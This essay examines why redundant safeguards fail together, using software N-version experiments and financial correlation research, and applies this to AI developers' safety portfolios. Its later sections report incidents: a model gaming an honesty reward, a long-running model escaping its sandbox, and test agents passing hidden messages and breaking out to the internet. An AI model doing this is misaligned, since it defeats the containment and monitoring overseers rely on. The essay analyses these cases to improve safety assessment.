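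In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to do the same job. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, on the assumption that different teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). By then, a two-version system controlled the flaps on an Airbus. Some supporters argued that the method allowed each version to be less reliable, and someone even suggested that developers could buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

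Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They gave all the students the same specification, revised after problems in an earlier experiment, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been tested on several million.

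The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst got 99 per cent of the cases right. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, far too many to be explained by chance, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

One of the shared mistakes was simple. Each program had to work out whether three radar points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a weak grasp of geometry, not to the specification. Keeping the students apart couldn't prevent this kind of mistake. In Knight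 and Leveson's early analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper was fairly cautious. The experiment covered one small program, most of the students had less than a year of outside experience, and Knight and Leveson wrote that the result did not mean the method should never be used. Nearly twenty years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

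The software versions did not fail independently, but having several still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that groups of three versions using majority voting were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were considerably worse than some individual programs. A developer's correlated portfolio could likewise be much better than a single bet but still much worse than the developer claims.

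The method is attracting interest again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of a program because language models have made them cheap to produce. But if the same model writes every version, the versions could easily share more mistakes than those written by the 27 students, because the students had learnt geometry from different teachers.

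### Eckhardt and Lee on difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains that programs can fail together, even if the teams that wrote them had no influence on one another, because some inputs are harder than others. It defines the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programs that would fail on it, out of all the programs that teams might have written.

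For any particular input, one program's failure doesn't make another's more likely. But users don't know in advance which inputs are hard. When one program fails on a random input, that is a sign that the input is a hard one, so a second program is more likely to fail on it as well. For two programs,

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is positive unless essentially all inputs are equally hard, so in practice separate teams should expect to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two similar coins under conditions that vary. If each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails with probability 0.26, compared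 with 0.25 if the tosses were independent.

The gap can be much larger when a system is usually reliable. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which 99 per cent of inputs cause no trouble and a few make most programs fail. One program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but the probability is actually 0.0037, about 110 times higher. Adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures, because most of them happen on inputs that are hard for most programs.

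The model of four AI bets has the same structure, except that the "inputs" are two possible states of the world. Difficulty is 0.9 if people can't judge a model's work and 0.15 if they can. The average difficulty is 0.3, so two independent bets would both fail with probability 0.09. The variance in difficulty adds another 0.09, so any two bets fail together twice as often as they would if they were independent. To establish independence, a developer would therefore have to show that no state of the world is much harder for its bets than any other. Showing that its teams work separately isn't enough.

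Variance is enough for a pair of bets, but for larger groups the reviewer needs to know how likely each level of difficulty is. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could capture that distribution. In one of their hypothetical examples, a majority vote among programs that each failed twice in ten thousand uses had to have a failure rate below one in a billion. Five versions would have been enough if they failed independently, but with shared difficulty it took seventeen.

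They also showed that adding versions can make a majority vote worse. If more than half of all possible programs would fail on some input, a larger vote is more likely to produce the wrong answer. Similarly, if a developer has several AI checkers vote on whether a model is safe, and most such checkers would miss a particular kind of deception, adding more checkers makes the vote more likely to miss it.

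### Littlewood and Miller on different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own pattern of difficulty. The formula becomes

chance that both fail = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance.

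The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair is less likely to fail together than two independent programs.

A developer would gain a lot from a bet of that kind. Suppose it adds a fifth bet that fails with probability 0.1 if people can't judge a model's work and 0.35 if they can. The new bet fails with probability 0.3 overall, like the others, but the chance that all five fail is 0.013, compared with 0.039 if the fifth bet were unrelated to the others and just as likely to fail. A commitment to stop training once people can no longer check the results might come close to being such a bet, if somebody noticed in time that they couldn't and the developer kept to the commitment.

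Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, though, so a reviewer should not accept it without direct evidence. Different methods usually help even without negative correlation. Suppose a developer can run five projects, has three equally good methods, and needs only one project to succeed. It should generally divide the projects two, two and one instead of three, one and one. There are exceptions when two out of three versions must work. A very different method can also be so unreliable that a second project using the better method would be safer, which is the same trade-off as with the unrelated fifth bet.

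### Two arguments for one safety claim

Arguments that a system is safe can also fail together. Engineers sometimes support one safety claim with two separate arguments, or "legs", so that a mistake in one doesn't undermine the whole case. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines how much confidence the second leg adds.

In their example, engineers want to show that a safety system will fail less than once in every thousand times it has to act. One leg of the argument is that the system passed a long series of tests, and the other is a formal verification that the program meets its specification. The tests are convincing only if the engineers can reliably recognise a wrong output, and the verification only if the specification is right. Doubts about these two conditions are probably linked, since engineers who misunderstood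 what the system should do could get both wrong.

Littlewood and Wright warn against claiming, for example, that two legs of an argument that each leave a 10 per cent doubt will together leave 1 per cent, as they would if the doubts were independent. In an example they considered reasonably plausible, the second leg reduced the doubt to a third of what the first had left.

They also found that a second leg can succeed completely and still reduce confidence in the claim. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that after the tests there is a 5 per cent chance that the engineers have misunderstood the task, so that both the specification and the test answers are wrong. In that case, there is a 50 per cent chance that the system isn't safe enough. Otherwise the chance is 1 per cent. The total doubt is

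0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 3.5 per cent.

Now suppose the program passes verification. Assume, as Littlewood and Wright do in one of their cautious assumptions, that any program would pass against a wrong specification. Assume also that only a perfect program would pass against a correct one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of having a perfect program. The pass then raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 5 to 21 per cent, and the total doubt to about 10 per cent. If the chance of a perfect program had been 80 per cent, the total doubt would have fallen slightly, to 3.1 per cent.

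Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts assess real systems. It could plausibly happen with interpretability. If a working tool nearly always reveals something odd inside a large model, finding nothing suggests the tool is broken. If the researchers also relied on that tool to design their behavioural tests, they should trust those tests less too.

### Inputs that nobody can measure

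A developer can't measure how often all its bets fail together by running a million trials, as Knight and Leveson could with their programs. If all the bets fail the first time it tries to control a model more capable than its staff, it may not get another attempt.

Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand requires about 4,600 uses without a failure. By the same reasoning, equal confidence that a portfolio's joint failure rate is below 13 per cent would require more than 30 successful attempts. Software engineers have a version of this problem even though they can repeat their tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable programs, and that the other arguments for independence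 are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

Developers can measure some of the inputs to this calculation, such as how often two checkers miss the same planted flaw. But they have to use judgement to estimate the chance that people will be unable to evaluate a future model's work, and the chance that a given bet would still work in that case. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a systematic way to assess confidence in a safety argument based on how its claims break down into smaller ones. A method like this can make judgements easier to inspect, but it can't replace the missing trials.

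The reviewer should therefore put a range on each input. Each of the first three rows in the table below changes one input of the four-bet model and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Range | Chance that all four bets fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the condition is false | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
| Chance that a bet fails if it is false | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Chance that a bet fails if it is true | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.131 to 0.134 |
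| All three together | as above | 0.02 to 0.33 |

The range of 2 to 33 per cent is very wide, and it should be wider still if the bets could become more strongly correlated in a crisis. But even its lower end is about three times the 0.8 per cent that came from treating the bets as independent. The table also shows that how well the bets work in ordinary conditions barely affects the result, so reviewers who disagree about that don't need to settle it. Evidence would be more useful on how likely the condition is to be false, and on whether any of the bets would still work if it were false.

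## Why correlations rise under stress, and what finance can teach a safety portfolio

The calculations so far treated the links between bets as fixed. Investors have long worried that the links between their holdings get stronger in bad times, when they most need those holdings to behave differently from one another. They have decades of price records to test this.

An investor diversifies by holding assets that don't all lose value together. The usual measure of an asset's risk is the standard deviation of its return, which is roughly how far the return tends to stray from its average. Its square is the variance. If an investor puts a fraction w of the money into asset A and the rest into asset B, and the two have a correlation of ρ, then

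portfolio variance = w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_B,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations. Suppose the investor splits the money equally between two shares that each have a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year. The portfolio's standard deviation is 14.1 per cent if the correlation is 0, 17.3 per cent if it is 0.5, and 19.5 per cent if it is 0.9.

Buying more shares of the same kind reduces risk only up to a point. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the portfolio's standard deviation never falls below 14.1 per cent, however many shares it holds. Two uncorrelated shares would achieve the same figure. So the investor needs to know the correlation, and a figure averaged over good and bad years may be wrong for the bad ones.

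### What happens when markets fall

*Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets* (Longin and Solnik, 2000) compared monthly returns on American shares with those in Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 1959 to 1996. Over the whole period, the correlation between the American and British markets was 0.52. The estimate was 0.68 for returns more than 10 percentage points below the average and 0.19 for returns more than 10 points above it. The other markets showed a similar pattern, although the difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant for Japan. These estimates depend on few observations, since the British market had only 19 monthly falls of more than 10 per cent over the period.

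The same thing happens within one country. Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, sorted American shares into groups and compared each group's weekly returns with the whole market's from 1963 to 1998. When a group and the market both fell, their correlation averaged about 0.88, compared with the 0.76 expected under a normal distribution (the bell curve). When both rose, the correlation was close to the expected value. Shares that investors buy for safety, such as those of utility companies, also showed this pattern. Among companies of similar size, the shares that usually reacted least to the market showed the largest difference between falls and rises.

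*When Diversification Fails* (Page and Panariello, 2018) extended the evidence to 2017 and to many other investments. The correlation between American and foreign shares was 0.87 in the worst 1 per cent of months for American shares since 1970, and −0.17 in the best 1 per cent. One per cent is only about six months, so Page and Panariello also gave some weight to less extreme months. Corporate bonds, property and hedge funds all moved more closely with shares when shares fell than when they rose. This was true even of hedge funds that aimed to be unaffected by the market.

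They also cite a study of a portfolio spread across American, foreign and emerging-market shares, bonds and property. In the 2008 crisis, the portfolio did 9 percentage points worse than a simple mix of 60 per cent American shares and 40 per cent American bonds. Many of the extra assets that had made it look safer fell along with American shares.

Mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from home loan repayments, looked like an exception in data that ended in February 2008. By the last quarter of that year, they were moving with shares too. A backup that has worked in every crisis so far may still fail in a different kind of crisis.

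Treasuries, which are US government bonds, have been a better backup because they have usually held their value or risen when shares fell sharply. But Page and Panariello found that shares were a less reliable backup for Treasuries, because they sometimes fell when Treasuries did. In April 2025, share prices fell steeply after the United States announced tariffs on most of its trading partners. Treasuries rose at first, but within days they were falling too, along with the dollar.

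### Has the link changed, or only the weather?

Two boats in a harbour rock partly because of the waves, which reach both, and partly because people are moving about on board. On a calm day, most of the rocking comes from the people, so the boats seem to move independently. In a storm, the waves matter far more, so the boats' movements become more correlated even though the boats are no more connected than before.

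Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997), in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, calculated how large this effect can be. Suppose two returns follow a normal distribution with a constant correlation of ρ. If an analyst selects only periods in which the first return has k times its usual variance, the measured correlation will be

ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/k).

If the true correlation is 0.5 throughout, an analyst will measure 0.77 in the most extreme tenth of cases, where the variance is about 4.4 times the usual level, and 0.42 in the other nine tenths. The analyst could easily mistake this difference for a near doubling in the strength of the link during the crisis.

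Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, corrected for this effect in three crises. In the month after the Hong Kong stock market began to crash in October 1997, its uncorrected correlation with 15 of 27 other markets rose significantly. After the correction, only its correlation with Italy did. Hong Kong's uncorrected correlation with the Netherlands was 0.35 over the whole period and 0.74 during the turmoil, but the correction lowered the turmoil figure to 0.40. They concluded that the markets had been closely linked all along.

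This result is less decisive than it sounds. Forbes and Rigobon state in the 2002 published version that the correction works "under certain assumptions". It requires that the shock travels only from Hong Kong to the other market and that no outside event hits both. A single month also provides little data. The corrected figure for the Netherlands has a standard error of about 0.25, so the test could have missed a considerable rise in correlation. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia, in *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, used a more general test on the same crisis and found that the link with Hong Kong had changed for 5 of 17 countries.

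The best evidence that greater volatility isn't the whole explanation is that correlations increase more in a crash than in a boom of the same size. Longin and Solnik allowed for the bias by calculating the correlation that a normal distribution would produce when both markets make a large move in the same direction. For moves beyond 10 percentage points, the predicted correlation was 0.21. The measured correlation was almost the same for rises, at 0.19, but more than three times as high for falls. Campbell, Koedijk and Kofman, in *Increased Correlation in Bear Markets*, also found higher correlations in extreme returns with a method designed to avoid the bias.

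The popular claim that all correlations go to 1 in a crisis is an exaggeration, as Page and Panariello acknowledge. Part of the rise comes from how correlations are measured, and part is probably real.

A reviewer of a safety portfolio should care about both parts, because several bets failing at once does the same damage whether their link is new or old. An old link is easier to deal with, since the reviewer can look for it before a crisis by asking what each bet depends on. The bets' past results are less likely to reveal it. Longin and Solnik calculate that if the true correlation is 0.5, the correlation within the calmer half of the data will be only 0.21. A developer whose models have so far been too weak to cause serious trouble has data only from calm conditions. Its safeguards may seem to fail separately because most of the failures have come from faults specific to one safeguard.

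### When one factor takes over

One reason investments fall together is that a single cause, such as a recession, becomes more important than their differences. The structured securities that helped cause the 2008 crisis show how badly people can underestimate such a cause.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the method with two bonds that each have a 10 per cent chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior claim fails only if both do. The chance of that is

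p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between the defaults. If the defaults are uncorrelated, the senior claim has a 1 per cent chance of failing and is ten times safer than either bond. If they are perfectly correlated, it has a 10 per cent chance and is no safer at all. Even a small error matters, because a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0 raises the chance from 1 to 1.9 per cent.

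Banks then applied the same method to the junior claims. If defaults are uncorrelated, a junior claim fails 19 per cent of the time. A bank can pool two junior claims from separate pairs of bonds and create a new senior claim that fails only when both do, which happens 3.6 per cent of the time. On paper, this new claim is safer than the original bonds, even though it is built from the riskiest claims. In a larger simulation by Coval and colleagues, claims built from the middle layers of 40 pools of fairly risky bonds could earn the top rating, AAA, if defaults in different pools were assumed to be unrelated.

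When American house prices fell, borrowers in many of these pools defaulted together. In 2007 Merrill Lynch had underwritten 30 AAA-rated tranches (layers of claims) of one such type of security, and the rating agencies later downgraded 27 to junk. The agencies had to estimate the chance that each loan would default, how much of it lenders would recover, and how correlated the defaults would be, and repackaging magnified errors in all three. They also had an incentive to be generous, since Moody's earned 44 per cent of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products.

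A developer's safety argument can have a similar structure. It combines audits, monitoring and interpretability, each unreliable, into a claim meant to be much more reliable than any one of them. The developer may then build a second layer on the first. For example, a model that passed the audits might help design the audits for its successor. Counting the new audits as separate evidence would repeat the banks' mistake.

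The equivalent of falling house prices is a model that is much more capable than its predecessors, or misaligned, or both. Such a model could surpass the helper models, produce work that people can't judge, recognise when it is being tested, and stop writing out readable reasoning. One training run could cause all four problems, even though a reviewer might list them separately.

Coval and colleagues found that structured securities were far less likely to survive a severe recession than ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating. The rating reflected how often a security would fail, but not whether it would fail at the same time as everything else. Likewise, the average failure rate of each of a developer's safeguards doesn't show whether all the safeguards would fail with its most capable model.

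Some safeguards also become more alike as conditions get worse. Page and Panariello explain why this happens to corporate bonds with an argument from the economist Robert Merton. A bond normally pays a fixed amount however well the company does, so it behaves differently from a share. But as the company approaches bankruptcy, bondholders expect to receive only what the company is still worth, so the bond starts to behave like a share.

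AI control, the safeguards meant to contain even a misaligned model, could change in much the same way. While the model is too weak to defeat these safeguards, it doesn't much matter whether alignment training worked. Once the model can defeat them, the developer is safe only if it doesn't want to. Alignment training is then the only defence left, although the developer seemed to have two in ordinary conditions.

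### When everyone has to sell

Investments can also fall together because the same people own them. Forbes and Rigobon describe a theory in which a crisis in one country leaves investors short of cash, so they sell their investments in other countries too. Prices then fall even in countries whose economies the crisis didn't affect.

Something like this probably happened in the week of 6 August 2007, when several hedge funds that picked shares with computer models suddenly lost a lot of money. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had needed to raise cash quickly, possibly because of losses in an unrelated market. Its sales would have moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then sold too, to limit their losses or reduce their borrowing. The strategies rebounded strongly on 10 August,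 which would be surprising if the companies had been in trouble. Khandani and Lo inferred this from fund returns and a simulated trading strategy, not from records of who sold what, so it remains a hypothesis.

An analyst could have studied all those companies without finding their shared weakness, because it was in the funds' finances. Similarly, two research bets can look independent in a table of technical conditions even though one manager can cancel both.

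Suppose a developer has one team that studies models' internals and another that designs secure computer systems to contain the models. The two methods have little in common technically, but the teams share a budget and computing pool, report to the same executives and work to the same launch deadline. If a competitor releases a better model, the executives may bring the launch forward and move computing power to the next training run. Both teams would then have less time and computing power, even though nothing had gone wrong with either method.

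A developer that replaces some of its researchers with copies of Claude is less exposed to resignations but more exposed to a shortage of computing power. That shortage is most likely when the company is training or selling its most capable models, which is also when it most needs the safety work.

The table below shows how four events could affect a portfolio through each route.

| Event | Conditions it could make false | Resources it could take away |
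|---|---|---|
| A new model is far more capable than expected | Helpers keep up with the model; people can judge its work | Staff move from research to urgent testing |
| A competitor releases a better model | Few directly, unless the developer responds with a rushed jump in capability | Time for audits; computing power |
| A deployed model causes serious harm | Tests resemble real use; monitoring catches bad behaviour | The same specialists leave several projects to investigate |
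| Senior safety researchers resign | People can judge specialised work | Expertise, and influence over the budget |

Three of the events could plausibly do both kinds of damage at once, so a reviewer who records only the technical conditions would miss much of the risk from competition and resignations. Investors face the same problem, and Page and Panariello advise them to test their portfolios against specific bad scenarios before deciding what to hold, instead of relying on average correlations. A developer could do the same by working out what each bet would receive if, for example, a launch moved forward by three months.

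### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's plan included several of the bets discussed earlier, such as scalable oversight, research on generalisation, automated interpretability and tests on deliberately misaligned models.

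Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become less of a priority than products. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (May 2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power.

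This fits the common-holder explanation quite well. Several lines of research lost their leaders and dedicated team at the same time, but not because an experiment had shown that the methods didn't work. The team had published encouraging results on weak-to-strong generalisation five months earlier. A reviewer who looked only at technical conditions in 2023 would have had no reason to expect these bets to be set back together.

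But this was more a joint setback than a joint failure. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research teams, and it has continued some of it, including the anti-scheming experiments it published with Apollo Research in 2025. A shortage of computing power was probably not the only cause, because Sutskever had taken part in the board's brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. That dispute was also a shared risk, because one of its central figures was leading several of the bets.

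Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have been weaker than it sounded, because it covered a share of the computing power secured by July 2023 and so would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's computing power then tripled, the team would have less than 7 per cent of the total. A reviewer should ask whether a developer has promised a fixed amount or a share of its future computing power, and who can change the promise.

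### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A pledge to stop can support every other bet, because it lets the developer wait if the audits aren't ready or nobody understands a warning sign. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* described the change that month.

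There is a reasonable case for this. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the world might get equally dangerous models slightly later from a less careful company, and Anthropic would have less influence over the industry. A promise that a company would probably break under pressure may also be worse than an honest statement of what it will do, because people may rely on the promise.

For Anthropic's own portfolio, however, the change weakens the backup when the company is most likely to need it. A close race leaves less time for audits, retraining and research, and it is also when Anthropic no longer promises to pause. The pledge still has some force when the company is well ahead and has time to wait, but the other bets are under less pressure then too. Before the change, a reviewer might have counted pausing as a bet that would hold up when the others were in trouble. Now pausing,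 like the other bets, depends partly on having enough time.

This case tests the common-holder explanation less directly than Superalignment does. Anthropic changed its promise, but that doesn't prove it would refuse to pause in a real emergency. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later in 2026. Still, a reviewer should consider a pause less reliable if it depends on the company's judgement at the time than if the company has committed to it, because the people making that judgement will be under the same pressure as everyone else in the company.

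### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Investors can estimate correlations, however imperfectly, because markets produce a price for every asset every day. Longin and Solnik had 456 months of returns and still found only about 20 extreme ones for each market. A developer has had only a few generations of models, each different from the last, and research bets have no daily price. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a number from finance, such as the rise from 0.52 to 0.68, to a safety portfolio. The evidence from finance is good reason to expect stronger links between bets in a crisis, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much stronger they will be.

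Investors also get to try again. Someone who lost money in 2008 could hold on until prices recovered, and funds that didn't sell in August 2007 saw much of the rebound within days. A developer that loses control of a very capable model may not get another chance, so average performance is a poor guide. A strategy that does well in 99 years out of 100 can be excellent for a pension fund but unacceptable if the damage done in the remaining year is permanent.

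The harm from common ownership could last longer in AI safety than it usually does in markets. When a fund is forced to sell its shares in a company, somebody else buys them and the company continues to operate. If a developer closes a research team, its members may take their knowledge elsewhere, but no buyer automatically takes over the project. However, a developer has more control than a fund that owes money to a bank. It can protect a budget in advance, or give someone outside the research division the power to delay a launch.

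The most important difference between an investor and a developer is what counts as a good result. The variance formula applies to an investor who adds up the returns on all the assets and wants a steady total. For a developer, one method that works may be enough, and several that nearly work may be worth little. Suppose the developer can fund either two methods that are each certain to get halfway to a solution, or two independent methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem. Average progress is the same, and the first pair has no variance, so a cautious investor would choose it. But that pair never solves the problem, while the second has a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one solution.

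A developer short of resources should respond differently from an investor short of cash. The investor can sell a quarter of every holding and keep the same mix. If the developer cuts four projects by a quarter each, it still has four bets, but all four may be too small to finish. It could do better to close one project and leave the other three intact, as long as it doesn't close the one that depends on different conditions from the rest.

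## Checking a developer's claim that its bets are independent

A reviewer checking a claim of independence should look for tests in which a model got past every safeguard and accidents in which several safeguards failed for the same reason, as well as calculating the chance of joint failure. A developer can dismiss the calculation because the reviewer had to guess most of the inputs, but such tests and accidents are harder to dismiss. The reviewer can organise the search for them around five questions.

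| Question | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Which bets can replace one another, and against which harm? | The developer names the harm and explains how each bet could prevent it alone | The "backups" are steps in one plan |
| What do these bets share? | Different conditions, models, staff and budgets | One model, computer system or manager behind several bets |
| Has anyone tried to beat them all at once? | A well-equipped team tried, failed and published its methods | A team got a model past everything |
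| What happened in real incidents? | One safeguard failed and another stopped the harm | One cause got past several safeguards |
| What has the developer done about the dependencies it knows of? | It has spent money, set dates and given someone the power to stop | It has announced an intention |

The reviewer can answer the first two questions from the list of bets and the tables of shared conditions. The other three need evidence that usually only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can produce. If the developer has none, the reviewer should record the claim as unsupported rather than false.

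### Trying to beat every check at once

A developer can plant flaws to test whether two checkers miss the same things, and it can test all its checks together by planting whole misaligned models. Suppose a red team builds 60 such models, and each of three checks misses six of them, as the developer predicted. If the misses were independent, we would expect about 0.06 models to get past all three checks. If three models do, that is strong evidence against the developer's claim of independence.

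A researcher at Anthropic proposed a test like this in the bumpers essay. The red team knows every check a model will face and tries to build a misaligned model that passes them all but still does something severely harmful (the researchers fake the harm). The author considered this a major priority, though second to building the checks.

If the red team succeeds, the checks are probably inadequate, and the developer learns where to improve them. If it fails, this shows only that these people couldn't build such a model in the time they had. The author called this "indirect and contingent" evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many ways.

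If the red team succeeds, the result shows which checks fail together. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a model like the one the team built, because the team knows all the safeguards and a real model may not. A failure is more informative if the developer publishes how hard the team tried, including how many models it built, how much computing power it used, and which checks came closest to being the only one the team hadn't defeated.

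Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind advise developers to separate the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. An engineer who missed an attack while building a safeguard will probably miss it again when testing that safeguard. Separation alone isn't enough, since students at two universities made the same geometry mistake in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

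It also helps less if both teams rely on the same AI. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) reports that the company used its strongest models to attack the environments in which it trains and tests new ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the models found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that much of the web uses. This was a serious test, but it could reveal only flaws that OpenAI's current models are able to find, and the company built these environments partly to hold their successors.

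METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that work on AI safety, tested a different layer. Each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several new weaknesses, mainly in how OpenAI monitors its agents.

One of these exercises tested containment and the other tested monitoring. A joint test would put the same misaligned model through audits, readings of its internals, monitoring and containment, and count how often it got past all four. A reviewer should ask for that number and the miss rate of each check.

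### Why the number of retraining rounds matters

The bumpers essay raises the concern that repeated retraining selects for models that evade the checks. Another problem would remain even if the checks stayed as good as ever, because a long run of failed attempts is evidence that aligned models are hard to make.

Suppose a developer thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Either way, 1 per cent of its attempts produce a misaligned model that passes every check. If alignment is easy, 50 per cent of attempts produce an aligned model, and if it is hard, only 1 per cent do. The remaining attempts produce models that fail the checks. If the first attempt passes, the model has about a 4 per cent chance of being misaligned. If ten attempts fail and the eleventh passes the same checks, the chance is about 49 per cent.

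A clean result can be reassuring or nearly worthless, depending on how many attempts came before it, so a developer should publish that number alongside the final result. A related argument is that the damage from retraining depends partly on how likely one thought misalignment was to begin with.

The developer should also publish what it changed in each round. The author wanted developers to look for the cause of a warning sign, for example by reading training logs or testing earlier versions of the model, rather than merely hide the first symptoms. If the warning sign suggests that the checks themselves have stopped working, another round of training is the wrong response.

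Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a round that addressed the cause. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding too many caveats to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training to return to a version from before the model had learnt these habits, and changed the tasks that had taught them. Penalising the notes instead might have taught the model only to stop writing them.

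### Reading an incident record

For each incident, a reviewer should ask what failed, what held, and whether one cause explains more than one of the failures.

Published incidents probably make safeguards look more correlated than they are, because a developer often has nothing to announce when a second safeguard stops something that the first one missed. Reports of near misses would help correct this bias. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, and six initial reports. A reviewer should check whether such reports include cases where a backup safeguard worked.

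### OpenAI's long-running model

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated computing environment they worked in. The new model often kept trying, and once spent an hour finding a way out to publish a result.

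OpenAI's evaluations hadn't revealed the behaviour, the sandbox didn't contain it, and controls that assessed one action at a time couldn't detect where a long series of actions was leading. These three safeguards had worked with models that gave up sooner. Greater persistence weakened all three at once, which explains most of what went wrong.

The limit on who could use the model held, as did monitoring and the ability to withdraw access. OpenAI paused the model's use, built new evaluations from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses low in severity. It then restored limited access.

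This is evidence in favour of OpenAI's portfolio, because a different kind of safeguard caught what the evaluations missed. But that safeguard worked on failures that were visible and small enough to survive, and Anthropic's bumpers also depend on failures being visible and survivable.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its security staff found evidence linking the company's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had applied the lesson about monitoring to the internal use of one model but not to its cybersecurity tests.

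### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI explained in its technical report on the incident that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability in sandboxes that should have had no route to the internet. The agents needed software packages, so the company supplied these through an internal service and gave many of the agents the same login.

Like Fukushima's basement, that service was a single point of failure for two safeguards, the separation between agents and their separation from the outside world. The agents used it to leave messages for one another, although each was supposed to be working on its own task, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

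The hole in containment also damaged alignment training. The research model behind most of the attack had gone through training while the message board and the route to the internet existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting at things it was not supposed to reach, and that this behaviour increased over one of the training runs. Anyone who counted alignment training and containment as two independent defences would have missed this link.

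The test itself added pressure. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

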